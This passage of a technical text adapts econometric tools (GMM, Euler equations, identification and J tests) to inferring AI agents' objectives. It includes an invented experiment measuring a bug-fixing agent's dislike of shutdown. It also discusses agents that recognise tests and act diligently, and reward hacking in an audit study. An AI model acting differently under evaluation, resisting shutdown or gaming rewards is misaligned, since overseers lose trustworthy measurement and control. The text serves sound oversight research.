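where V′ is the value of everything from the next period onwards, and C is the certain value that the agent would accept in its place. If γ = ρ, this factor is 1 and the ordinary equation returns. Otherwise the distant future no longer cancels, and the observer generally has to specify what the agent knows. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin avoided this for investors by using the return on a broad stock index to measure the return on their total wealth. There is no such index for the future of a bug-fixing agent.

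An agent may also judge a gamble by one of its quantiles. The τ-quantile is the value that the outcome exceeds with probability 1 − τ, so an agent with τ = 0.5 judges a gamble by its median. It doesn't care whether the best of five equally likely outcomes is worth 10 or 100, as long as the median stays the same. An agent with a lower τ pays more attention to bad outcomes and is therefore more cautious.

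Liu, de Castro and Galvao (2026), in *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation*, show how to estimate τ together with the other parameters. With power utility, the quantity βRₜ₊₁(cₜ₊₁/cₜ)^(−ρ) no longer has to average 1. Instead, its τ-quantile has to equal 1, given what the agent knew. The moment restriction becomes

E[ zₜ (Iₜ₊₁ − τ) ] = 0

where I is 1 if the quantity turns out to be at most 1, and 0 otherwise. The observer counts how often it falls below 1 and ignores by how much.

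Ordinary moments would give the wrong answer for this agent. Suppose τ = 0.4 and the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2. If the quantity's 40th percentile is 1, its average is about 1.07. An observer who knows ρ but forces the average to equal 1 will estimate β as 0.89 when its true value is 0.95.

The quantile of a logarithm is the logarithm of the quantile, so taking logs does not add the troublesome risk term that appears in an ordinary Euler equation. However, errors in recorded spending generally do not cancel in a quantile as they do in an average of logs.

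The observer needs at least two assets to identify τ. With one asset, an observer who wrongly assumes τ = 0.5 can offset the mistake by changing β, which in the example means lowering log β by 0.05. A second asset for which the standard deviation is only 0.05 would require a change of 0.01, so no single β can offset the mistake for both assets.

Estimation is awkward because the value of I jumps between 0 and 1 as the parameters change, so Liu and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve. In simulations with 1,500 observations and a true τ of 0.7, the typical error in τ was 0.04 when the two assets behaved differently and 0.09 when they behaved almost identically.

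They also applied the method to 525 American households between 2005 and 2009.

| Parameter | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| β | 1.20 | 1.05 to 1.35 |
| ρ | 1.21 | 0.28 to 2.13 |

Liu and colleagues interpret the value of τ as slight risk aversion. But their model assumes that β is below 1, and the whole interval for β lies above 1. The data may explain this. The study measures returns by the growth of each household's assets, which also includes any new saving. Its second asset, "total assets", contains the first, financial assets. The sample also covers only three periods, one of which includes the 2008 financial crisis, a surprise that hit many households at once.

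Even with better data, the estimate of τ would depend on the assumption that the agent has rational expectations. An agent that maximises the median, but is so pessimistic that it mistakes the true 40th percentile for the median, makes the same choices as a correctly informed agent with τ = 0.4.

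## Checking for too little variation, binding limits and imperfect optimisation

Even if an agent has accurate beliefs and no hidden reward shocks, the observer can still infer the wrong reward function. The agent may have faced nearly the same trade-off every time. A rule may have blocked the small change the observer is considering. Or the agent may not have found its best choice.

### Too little variation

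The agent with a compute budget had ρ = 2 and β = 0.95, and the observer recovered both because the agent faced two different returns. If the return is always 1.21, the log shows only that spending grows by 7.2% in each period. An agent with ρ = 2 and β = 0.95 behaves like this, but so does one with ρ = 1 and β = 0.886, which is less patient and also minds uneven spending less. Every pair on the line

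log β = 0.0697ρ − 0.1906

fits the log exactly, so more runs would not help.

Adding instruments would not help either. The observer can use the return as an instrument to get a second restriction, but when the return never changes, that restriction is just the first multiplied by 1.21.

The *rank condition* detects this. The observer builds a matrix with one row for each restriction and one column for each parameter, where each entry shows how fast the restriction's average changes as the parameter changes. For the logarithmic Euler equation, with columns for log β and ρ, the two cases are

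returns of 1.21 and 1.00: rows (1, −0.0697) and (1, 0.0256)

return of 1.21 only: rows (1, −0.0697) and (1.21, −0.0843)

The first matrix has rank 2, which matches the number of unknowns. The second has rank 1. Arellano, Hansen and Sentana (2011) explain in *Underidentification?* that having as many restrictions as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient for identification, and that full rank guarantees that no other solution lies close to the true one. There could still be another one further away.

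The continue-or-submit regression has the same weakness. Without the steps that raised the chance of success by only 0.02, b = 10 and c = 0.8 would fit as well as the true b = 5 and c = 0.3, and the agent's threshold for continuing would appear to be 0.08 instead of 0.06.

### Weak identification

Returns of 1.20 and 1.21 barely satisfy the rank condition. The agent's spending grows by 6.8% at the first and 7.2% at the second, and the observer has to infer ρ from that small difference. If sampling noise raises the measured difference in log growth by 0.002, the estimate of ρ is 1.35. If it lowers the difference by the same amount, the estimate is 3.86. With returns of 1.00 and 1.21, the same errors would give estimates of 1.96 and 2.04.

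Stock and Wright (2000), in *GMM with Weak Identification*, study parameters for which wrong values violate the moment restrictions so slightly that the violation is hard to distinguish from noise. They model this by letting the violation shrink at the same rate as the noise as the sample grows, so the estimate of a weakly identified parameter never settles on the true value. The errors also affect estimates of the other parameters, which still converge but no longer follow the normal distribution that ordinary confidence intervals assume. Stock, Wright and Yogo, in *A Survey of Weak Instruments and Weak Identification in Generalized Method of Moments*, say that a large sample does not guard against these problems.

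For the consumption Euler equation, Stock and Wright treat ρ as weakly identified and the discount factor β as strongly identified, because for any given ρ a simple average determines β. Consistent with this, Hansen and Singleton's estimate of β is precise and their estimate of ρ is very uncertain. Such studies use past returns and past spending growth as instruments, which predict current returns and spending growth poorly in American data since the Second World War.

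When the instruments predict almost nothing, the usual two-step estimate also tends towards the parameters that minimise the forecast errors. These can be quite different from the parameters the observer wants, which make those errors unpredictable.

Stock and Wright address this by testing each candidate value directly instead of building an interval around the best estimate. In large samples, the GMM criterion at the true parameters follows a chi-squared distribution however weak the identification, provided the observer recalculates the weights at each candidate. The observer keeps every candidate whose criterion is below the critical value. Stock and Wright call the set of kept candidates an *S-set*.

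In the example with returns of 1.20 and 1.21, suppose the estimated difference in log growth is exactly right, at 0.0041, with a standard error of 0.003. The conventional 95% interval for ρ runs from −0.8 to 4.8, while the S-set contains every ρ above 0.83. The conventional interval wrongly excludes values such as ρ = 10, which implies a difference of 0.0008, only 1.1 standard errors from the estimate.

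If an S-set covers every possible value, the log contains almost no information about the parameter. If the set is empty, no value satisfies the restrictions, so some assumption is wrong. A small S-set is harder to interpret because it could come from a precise estimate of a correct model or from a wrong model that the data are almost strong enough to reject. In their application to American consumption, Stock and Wright found considerable evidence of weak identification, and their S-sets typically differed from the conventional sets.

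### Testing for underidentification

Arellano and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the parameters are not identified, and check whether the data contradict it. If they are right, a whole curve of parameter values satisfies the restrictions. The observer therefore picks several values of ρ, writes out the restrictions once for each, and estimates a separate β for each. The J test then applies to this enlarged system. If it rejects, no such curve fits, which is evidence that the parameters are identified. (This assumes that the original model passes its own J test. If not even one point fits, the failure of a curve is no comfort.)

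For the logarithmic Euler equation, the hypothesis that every ρ fits, with a suitable β, is true exactly when the instruments predict neither the return nor the growth of spending. An ordinary check of instrument strength usually covers only one of the two.

Arellano and colleagues apply the test to 288 months of American household spending between 1980 and 2004, with one restriction for stocks and one for bonds. The standard model fits best when ρ is about 53 and β is 0.395. The test uses five values of ρ between 50 and 55, and the table shows three of them.

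| ρ | β estimated separately (standard error) | β estimated jointly (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.435 (0.044) | 0.442 (0.032) |
| 52.5 | 0.404 (0.044) | 0.406 (0.032) |
| 55 | 0.375 (0.043) | 0.370 (0.020) |

The p-value is 0.86, so the data give no reason to prefer one point on this curve over another. Joint estimation locates the curve more precisely but cannot identify which point on it is correct.

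They also test a model from Narayana Kocherlakota and Luigi Pistaferri, in which people have private information and inequality in spending affects asset prices. Its best estimate of ρ is 5.3, which is much more believable. But the p-value for a curve between 5 and 6 is 0.62, so again there is little evidence against underidentification.

Arellano and colleagues advise considerable caution about these results because they chose each range after seeing where the model fitted best, which changes the distribution of the test statistic. The test also covers only the kind of curve the observer specifies in advance, and a high p-value does not prove that the curve exists.

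### Binding limits

If a rule stops the agent from shifting spending in one direction, its Euler equation becomes an inequality.

For example, an agent has 197.5 credits to use over two periods, with ρ = 2, β = 0.95 and a return of 1.00. With no limit, it spends 100 now and 97.5 later. The last column shows the estimate from an observer who knows ρ but ignores the limit.

| Limit | Spent now | Spent later | Condition that holds | Estimated β |
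|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97.5 | u′(now) = βu′(later) | 0.95 |
| At most 95 now | 95 | 102.5 | u′(now) ≥ βu′(later) | 1.16 |
| At most 95 later | 102.5 | 95 | u′(now) ≤ βu′(later) | 0.86 |

A cap on current spending makes the agent look more patient than it is, and a cap on later spending has the opposite effect. Treating the same choices as inequalities gives correct but loose bounds. β is at most 1.16 under the first cap and at least 0.86 under the second.

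Limits can also distort the estimate of ρ. Suppose the agent receives 100 credits each period and cannot borrow against future credits. When the return is 1.00, it would like to spend more now and less later, but the limit holds it to 100 each period. When the return is 1.21, it saves, and its spending grows by 7.2% as before. An observer who ignores the borrowing limit concludes that β = 1.00 and ρ = 2.73. These values fit both observations exactly, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from the log.

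One response is to add a multiplier for the limit, as for the vehicle's steering. This multiplier must be zero whenever the limit is slack, a rule called *complementary slackness*. Chan and colleagues describe how to use this rule to find the objectives that could explain a decision when both the objective and the limits are linear. Suppose an agent divides 10 hours between testing and reviewing. It may test for at most 4 hours, and it tests for 4 and reviews for 6. An observer who ignored the limit on testing would conclude that the agent values an hour of each equally, since it did some of both. Using complementary slackness, the observer would conclude only that the agent values an hour of testing at least as much as an hour of reviewing.

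Forbidden actions have a similar effect on choice probabilities. Suppose that an outage prevents submission in half of the runs at one step, and that the agent submits in 20% of the others. The observer then sees a submission in 10% of all runs. The log-odds of continuing are 2.20 instead of 1.39, so the reward for that step looks 0.81 higher than it is. If the action is never available, the observer may infer that the agent has an enormous aversion to it.

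### Evidence from household borrowing

Economists have looked for this problem among families who cannot borrow against future wages. Researchers cannot directly observe how strongly the borrowing limit affects a family's spending, so they need a proxy. Zeldes (1989), in *Consumption and Liquidity Constraints*, split American families in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics by how likely they were to be at their limit. A family with ample savings can draw on them to spend more today, so its Euler equation should hold. A family at its limit spends less than it wants today, and its spending should then grow faster than the equation predicts. The results generally supported the view that an inability to borrow affects the spending of a significant part of the population.

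An earlier survey, *Tests for Liquidity Constraints* (1985), reached a similar conclusion and pointed to the gap between borrowing and lending rates. That gap turns the equality into two inequalities. If the agent can lend at 1.00 and borrow at 1.21, does neither, and spends the same in both periods, then β lies between 0.83 and 1.00.

The evidence for borrowing constraints is mixed. David Runkle in 1991 and Marjorie Flavin in 1994 found no sign of them. Families with small reserves also usually face more risk, which alone can make their spending grow faster, so faster growth in that group does not prove that a borrowing limit was binding.

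The task is easier for an observer with access to the agent's configuration, which may list its limits. The observer can safely drop periods in which the agent was already at its borrowing limit when it chose, because the agent knew this at the time. It is not safe to drop periods because the agent hit a limit *afterwards*. If hitting the limit was a surprise, the remaining forecast errors would no longer average to zero.

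### Choices that are not the best

A first-order condition can hold at the worst choice as well as the best. Suppose an agent that has been testing for x hours finds bugs at a rate of x(6 − x) per hour. The rate is low at first, while the agent sets up its tests, and low again once few bugs remain. If the agent stops after five hours, it is finding 5 bugs an hour at that point, so the observer infers that it values saving an hour as much as finding 5 bugs.

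An agent that stops after one hour is also finding 5 bugs an hour when it stops, so the first-order condition again gives a cost of 5 bugs per hour. But this agent stopped while its rate of finding bugs was rising. If an hour cost it 5 bugs, it would have done better not to test at all, and better still to test for five hours. No constant hourly cost makes one hour the best choice, so the observer should reject the model instead of reporting a cost of 5.

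To catch such cases, the observer has to check that the gain from a further change is falling at the point the agent chose. In the budget problem, this requires ρ to be positive. The Norwegian estimate of about −6, taken literally, would put households at the worst division of their spending instead of the best. With several choices, the observer also has to consider joint changes. Suppose the agent gains nothing from more testing alone or from more time reading test results alone, but would gain from more of both. The first-order conditions hold, but the agent could do better. If it would also lose by doing more of one and less of the other, it is at a *saddle point*. Even an agent that passes these checks may have missed a much better plan that is very different from its current one.

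### Small mistakes, large errors

An agent whose training stopped early may choose close to its optimum and lose very little, but even a small deviation can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent has 200 credits for two periods, a return of 1.00 and no limits. With ρ = 2 and β = 0.95, it should spend 101.3 now and 98.7 later. If it spends 100 in each period instead, it loses the equivalent of about 0.03 credits. But an observer who knows ρ will estimate β as 1.00, which would mean that the agent does not discount the future.

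This happens because, near the best choice, the agent's loss grows with the square of its deviation, while the error in the inferred reward grows roughly in proportion to the deviation. If training had moved the agent halfway from an even split to its best plan, the observer would estimate β as 0.975. The error would be half as large, and the agent's loss a quarter as large. An agent's excellent performance is therefore weak evidence that the observer has inferred its objective correctly. The error is also biased towards whatever the agent did before training, so averaging over many runs does not remove it.

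Chan and colleagues distinguish methods that require the observed decision to be exactly optimal from methods that penalise any shortfall. With the second kind, the observer can look for rewards that make the agent's behaviour *nearly* optimal. If the observer allows for waste of up to 0.1% of the budget, an even split is consistent with any β from 0.88 to 1. This wide range reflects the uncertainty about β better than a single estimate of 1.00.

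Fewer parameter values fit the observed behaviour when a poor choice would waste more of the budget. If the return were 2.00, an agent with ρ = 2 and β = 0.95 that still spent the same amount in both periods would waste about 2.5% of its budget, so the same tolerance of 0.1% would rule out this pair of parameters.

### What the J test can miss

A binding limit or unfinished training can make the J test reject the model, but the rejection doesn't show which of them caused it or whether the failure matters. Hansen argues that models are deliberate simplifications, so the important criticism is that a model has missed something essential to the question. With enough data, the test will reject a model for a flaw too small to affect the answer.

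Passing the test can be very weak evidence that a reward function is correct. Noise that makes the estimates imprecise also makes violations hard to detect, and any wrong reward function that satisfies the same restrictions will pass however large the sample.

New data are a stronger check only if they come from different conditions. New runs at a return of 1.21 would fit every pair on the line of solutions from the first example equally well. Runs at a return of 1.00 would distinguish between the pairs, because spending should fall by 2.5% if ρ = 2 and β = 0.95, and by 11.4% if ρ = 1 and β = 0.886.

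The same approach exposes the hidden borrowing limit. The observer who estimated β = 1.00 and ρ = 2.73 would predict that spending grows by 3.5% at a return of 1.10, but it actually grows by 2.2%. If the limit caused this error, removing it should bring the estimate of β back down to 0.95.

The observer can do this kind of check without an environment model, by keeping the estimated parameters fixed and testing whether the moment restrictions still hold in the new runs, allowing for the uncertainty in the estimates. Because no parameters are fitted to the new runs, the observer can use every restriction to look for mistakes.

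A J test and a held-out return cannot detect every wrong estimate. If training starts from even spending and stops when the agent's log growth is half of what would be best at each return, the agent behaves exactly like a fully trained one with ρ = 4 and β = 0.95. These wrong parameters will predict its spending perfectly until training resumes. If the estimate of ρ then falls from 4 towards 2, the agent probably had not finished learning, although further training might also have changed its objective.

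## Applying the method to an AI agent

An observer can create the variation these checks need if they can save an AI agent's state, change one condition and run the agent again. The agent that either continues or submits is a good candidate because submission ends the run.

### Designing the experiment

The observer first lists what the agent's objective might depend on. Suppose the list contains whether the patch works, how many compute credits a step uses, and whether the operator shuts the run down before the agent can submit. Let q be the chance that the patch would work if submitted now, and q′ the chance after one more step. That step uses x credits and carries a risk h of a shutdown.

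The candidate reward is b for submitting a working patch, −k − cx for taking a step, and −d for being shut down. An agent that is shut down also loses its patch, so a positive d means that it dislikes shutdown over and above that loss. With mean-zero shocks and no discounting, the derivation used earlier for the continue-or-submit agent gives

ln(p_continue / p_submit) + (1 − h) ln p′_submit = −k − cx + b[(1 − h)q′ − q] − dh + error

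where p′_submit is the probability of submitting at the next step if the run survives. The observer sets h and can count the probabilities, so only k, c, b and d are unknown.

The experiment then has five steps:

1. Save the agent's complete state, including its files and everything in its context, at several points in ordinary runs.
2. In copies of each state, choose the price and the shutdown risk of the next step at random, and tell the agent both. Later steps go back to the usual price and no risk.
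3. Replay the choice many times and count how often the agent continues.
4. Make copies of the agent take one more step, test the resulting patches to measure q′, and replay the next choice to measure p′_submit. The step may turn out differently each time, so the observer should repeat it and average the logarithms of the probabilities.
5. Run the regression, and use the estimates to predict choices in an environment held back from it.

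Agents that write out their reasoning before they choose complicate the third step. Two replays can produce different reasoning, and the regression treats these differences as shocks that disappear after the choice. But the text stays in the context and may affect the agent's next choice. The observer can delete the reasoning after each choice, or count it as part of the state and replay only the choice that follows it. The second option may leave almost no variation to study, because the reasoning often determines the choice.

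### An invented data set

The numbers in this table are invented. The true values are k = 0.1, c = 0.2, b = 5 and d = 0, so this agent has no reason to avoid shutdown except to keep its patch. The shares continuing include the sampling error expected from 5,000 replays per row. The other columns contain no errors, to keep the example short.

| Saved state | Price | Shutdown risk | q, q′ | Continues | Submits at next step | Left-hand side |
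|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50, 0.60 | 75.7% | 40% | 0.22 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.50, 0.60 | 66.8% | 40% | −0.22 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.70, 0.72 | 61.6% | 50% | −0.22 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.70, 0.72 | 52.7% | 50% | −0.59 |
| A | 1 | 20% | 0.50, 0.60 | 58.8% | 40% | −0.38 |
| B | 1 | 20% | 0.70, 0.72 | 40.6% | 50% | −0.94 |

In the first row, the log-odds of continuing are 1.136 and the logarithm of 0.4 is −0.916, so the left-hand side is 0.22. Raising the price by two credits lowers it by 0.44 in state A and 0.36 in state B, an average of 0.40, so the agent's disutility is 0.20 per credit. Least squares gives the other parameters. The last column shows the estimates an observer would get by relating the log-odds directly to the price, the gain q′ − q and the shutdown risk, without accounting for the future.

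| Parameter | True value | Estimate (standard error) | Estimate ignoring the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| k, fixed cost of a step | 0.10 | 0.11 (0.04) | −0.51 |
| c, cost per credit | 0.20 | 0.20 (0.02) | 0.20 |
| b, value of a working patch | 5 | 5.2 (0.3) | 8.3 |
| d, dislike of shutdown | 0 | −0.15 (0.23) | 4.1 |

At the usual price, a step costs 0.31 and is worth taking only if it raises the chance of success by at least 0.06. Six rows and four unknowns leave two surplus restrictions, for which the J statistic is about 1.8, well below the 5% critical value of 5.99.

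The observer who ignored the future would reach the alarming but false conclusion that the agent dislikes being shut down about half as much as it values a working patch. The agent avoids the risky step because a shutdown would make it lose the patch and any chance to improve it.

For the held-back environment, suppose the observer picks a new codebase with a deadline that forces the agent to submit after at most one more step. That step costs 2 credits, carries no risk, and raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.48. The estimates predict that the agent will continue 48% of the time, and in the invented data it continues in 47% of replays. The estimates made by ignoring the future predict 68%.

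The deadline also helps with a problem specific to language models. A language model chooses by random sampling, so it may gain nothing from the randomness, like the trembling agent described earlier. An observer who assumes this subtracts the entropy of the next choice from the value of that choice. The same six rows then give b = 5.0 and d = 0.67, almost three standard errors above zero, and J is still only 2.0. The table therefore cannot show whether the agent dislikes shutdown. But with a deadline there is no next choice to value, and this second set of estimates predicts that the agent will continue 64% of the time, which the observed 47% rules out.

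### What is easier than with people

An observer can replay an AI agent from the same saved state 5,000 times, which was impossible with Harold Zurcher's monthly decisions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' method needs many agents in the same situation at the same moment to estimate choice probabilities, and the replays supply them. Replays also show what another step would have achieved in runs where the agent submitted, which submission logs don't record. Because the rest of the context is the same in every copy, the observer can estimate c by comparing the agent's choices at different prices within a saved state, without knowing what else in the context affected them.

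Sometimes the observer can read the agent's choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them by counting choices. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this conversion is exactly the choice rule with extreme value shocks. The *temperature* setting, which controls how random the output is, corresponds to the size of the shocks. If the agent expresses its choice in a single token and the observer has access to the logits, one pass through the model gives the log-odds with no sampling error. Economists have to assume a distribution for the shocks, but here the sampler's design determines it. The design does not determine whether the agent plans as if it benefits from the shocks.

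Replays help even when no action ends the run or resets the state. In that case, the observer must estimate the value of future states, often by minimising the squared gap between a state's estimated value and the value implied by what happened next. Kang notes that squaring causes a bias when the log contains only one outcome for each action. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the observer correctly estimates its average value as 1. The gap is −1 or 1, so the squared gap averages 1 even though the estimate is correct. An observer who can replay the action can draw two independent outcomes and multiply their gaps, and this product averages zero.

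### What is harder

The saved context contains everything the agent has read, but the observer still has to work out which parts matter. Mistakes here affect the estimate of b more than that of c, because estimating b requires comparing different states. Suppose state B's context includes a message that a reviewer is waiting, and this lowers the log-odds of continuing by 0.16. An observer who overlooks the message will attribute the effect to B's smaller gain from another step. In the rows without shutdown risk, this would raise the estimate of b from about 5 to about 7. One remedy is to randomise the gain as well, for instance by promising some copies of the agent a better test suite at the next step.

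The objective may also change with the prompt. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an "economist" or a "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially less consistent. The observer can estimate the parameters separately for each prompt and use a J test to check whether one set of parameters fits all the prompts. If it does not, estimates from one prompt can't be relied on to predict behaviour under another.

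The layout of the options can also affect the agent's choice. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investments, many almost always picked the same label. The observer can list "continue" first in half of the replays and "submit" first in the other half, then average the log-odds from the two halves. This removes the effect of position if being listed first adds the same amount to an option's log-odds each time.

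Adding a third option worse than both others also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster measure this with an index that equals 1 if the odds between the original options stay the same. In a single comparison, a score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. Claude 4.6 Sonnet averaged 0.50 and GPT-4o averaged 0.30. An observer should therefore keep the list of available actions fixed, because giving the bug-fixing agent a useless extra tool could change the penalty it appears to place on each step.

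### When the agent recognises a test

People in economic experiments usually know they are in one, but an AI agent may or may not know, and the observer may be unable to tell. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

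These figures come from one training run, so they do not show how often another agent would notice a randomised price. But we can use them to illustrate how recognising a test would change the estimates. Suppose that in state A, an agent that recognises a test continues 95% of the time, whatever the price, to look diligent. When it does not recognise a test, it behaves as before, with c = 0.20. The figures below leave out sampling error.

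| Recognises the test at price 1 | Recognises the test at price 3 | Continues at price 1 | Continues at price 3 | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 75.3% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 20.6% | 20.6% | 79.4% | 72.9% | 0.18 |
| 2% | 20.6% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 0.07 |

If the agent is equally likely to recognise a test at either price, the estimate of c falls only slightly. But an unusual price may itself lead the agent to recognise the test. In the last row, the agent appears roughly a third as sensitive to the price as it really is. Choosing the price at random makes it independent of everything that came before, but the price can still change the agent's behaviour by making it suspicious. The price is then no longer a valid instrument, because it affects the choice through something other than the cost of a step.

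A held-back test may not reveal this, since the agent can recognise it as a test too. Checking that the agent continues equally often in tests and in real work at the usual price is not enough either. In the last row, it continues 75.7% of the time in tests and 75.3% when it suspects nothing, a difference that could easily be noise. The two situations differ noticeably only at the unusual price.

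The observer therefore needs some price variation in real work. An operator could randomise prices for a small share of ordinary jobs, within the range the agent already sees, and check whether the estimates from the tests predict the agent's choices on those jobs. The observer could instead discard the runs in which the agent writes that it is being tested, but this is a weaker remedy because an agent can recognise a test without saying so.

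If the operator randomises the price only in tests, the estimates describe how the agent behaves in tests. Applying them to real work requires assuming that the agent responds to prices the same way there, and the random assignment provides no evidence for that.

### What studies of language models have found

Economists have long tested whether a person's choices could have come from maximising any utility function. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues that applied such a test to GPT-3.5. The model divided budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, food and other people's welfare. The test checks for cycles, such as choosing bundle A when B was affordable, then choosing B when A was cheaper. On an index where 1 means perfect consistency, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in every domain, higher than human subjects in similar experiments. But the study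 used relatively few budgets, and choices based on many different objectives would pass the test equally well.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated the utilities of 23 models by asking which event each preferred in pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of preferences formed a cycle. The models were mostly stating preferences about hypothetical events, with nothing at stake. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities carry over only partly to other kinds of question.

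Two of their experiments are relevant to choices over time. In the first, they described 20 small problems, each with two possible starting points and two possible outcomes, and fitted a reward to the outcomes. The larger the model, the better this reward explained the model's ratings of the starting points. The researchers had supplied the complete environment, including the transition probabilities.

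In the second, models chose between $1,000 now and a different amount after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's choices fitted a *hyperbolic* discount curve much better than one with a constant discount factor β. For example, if a reward n months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its immediate value, delaying it from today to next month reduces its value by 9%, but delaying it from month ten to month eleven reduces its value by only 5%. The Euler equations derived earlier assume a constant β, so they would be wrong for an agent that really chooses this way.

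Buchanan and Foster's study is the closest to the econometric approach. Twelve models chose between investments, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. The researchers assumed that an investment is worth μ − β(σ² + μ²), where β measures risk aversion, not discounting. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Given a choice between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and one of 8% with a standard deviation of 25%, Qwen would favour the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one.

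They also trained copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen level of risk aversion, then estimated that level from the models' new choices. The estimates were 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Both are close, but each differs from its target by more than three of the reported standard errors, even though the paper says both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Every choice in the study was a single token produced without reasoning, so the results may not apply to an agent that reasons before acting.

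Inverse reinforcement learning can be tested by training a model on a known reward and then trying to recover that reward. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues did this with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, which they trained to avoid toxic text. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained models' non-toxic outputs higher than the original models' toxic ones. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, although the abstract gives a maximum of 85%. The task was easier than recovering an unknown objective, because the researchers had already sorted the pairs by toxicity. In a simpler demonstration, the recovered reward identified 90% of the non-toxic examples, but its ranking of the examples correlated with the true ranking at only 0.40.

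In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, because many rewards can explain the same outputs. They used models with up to 8 billion parameters, divided the data into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. They then trained new models on the average inferred reward. Training on the reward from the first round led to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, cut-off text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did.

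Bou and colleagues treat the distribution's shrinking volume as evidence that the reward is becoming better identified. But the volume can shrink while some weights remain undetermined, so an observer still has to check for the flat directions described earlier.

*IR³* (2026) proposes a similar audit for reward hacking. The audit would infer a separate reward model, then search that model for the features responsible. According to the paper, researchers have rarely used inverse reinforcement learning to audit language models after training.

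None of these studies had to model an unknown environment. Most treat each answer as a complete decision with no later consequences. Joselowitz and colleagues treat writing as a sequence of choices, but each new state is just the text so far plus one more token. No published study appears to have used an Euler equation or a moment restriction to infer an AI agent's objective, so the method described here is untested on agents whose actions have lasting and uncertain effects.

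### What the estimate refers to

Suppose the observer finds that the bug-fixing agent requires a gain of 0.06 before it takes another step. This number could describe the reward developers used in training, a goal represented inside the model, or only the agent's behaviour.

The first claim is the easiest to check, because the developers know what reward they used. If they set the penalty for each step at 0.02 of the reward for a working patch, the estimate of 0.06 is wrong about the training reward. It may still describe the agent's behaviour correctly, since training may have stopped early or taught the agent something its developers did not intend.

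The recovered rewards in *Insights from the Inverse* predicted human toxicity labels slightly better than the training reward did. They were good toxicity classifiers, but this is not evidence that they closely matched the training reward.

Developers also often penalise a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour, as Bou and colleagues did. In a one-step choice, the trained model's log-odds then equal the original model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by the penalty's weight. If the original model continued 60% of the time and the trained one continues 80% of the time, their log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39. The reward accounts for 0.98 of the 1.39, and the other 0.41 comes from the original model. An observer with access to the original model can correct for this by dividing each choice probability in the regression by the original model's probability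 of the same action.

For the second claim, the observer has to look inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity. In the largest models, probes predicted preferences almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This shows that the model contains information about what it will prefer, but it may not use that information in the form the probe finds. A stronger test would be to change the activity that seems to represent the cost of a step and check whether the agent's choices shift by the amount the estimated c predicts.

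Buchanan and Foster treat the logits as utilities, but that alone does not show that a model has a goal, because every model that samples from logits has such "utilities", even one with random weights. Their better evidence is that one simple formula explains each model's choices fairly well across hundreds of pairs of investments.

The third and most modest claim is that the estimate summarises many choices in a few numbers. The estimate succeeds if those numbers predict new choices, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly recommends treating revealed-preference tests of language models as diagnostics of a trained system, because the results change with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

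A summary of the agent's past choices may be enough to predict how it will respond if a step costs 2 credits instead of 1. The summary is less useful to an operator deciding whether to give the agent new permissions. An agent with a stable internal goal might pursue that goal in the new setting, but a summary gives no particular reason to expect the same numbers to hold there.
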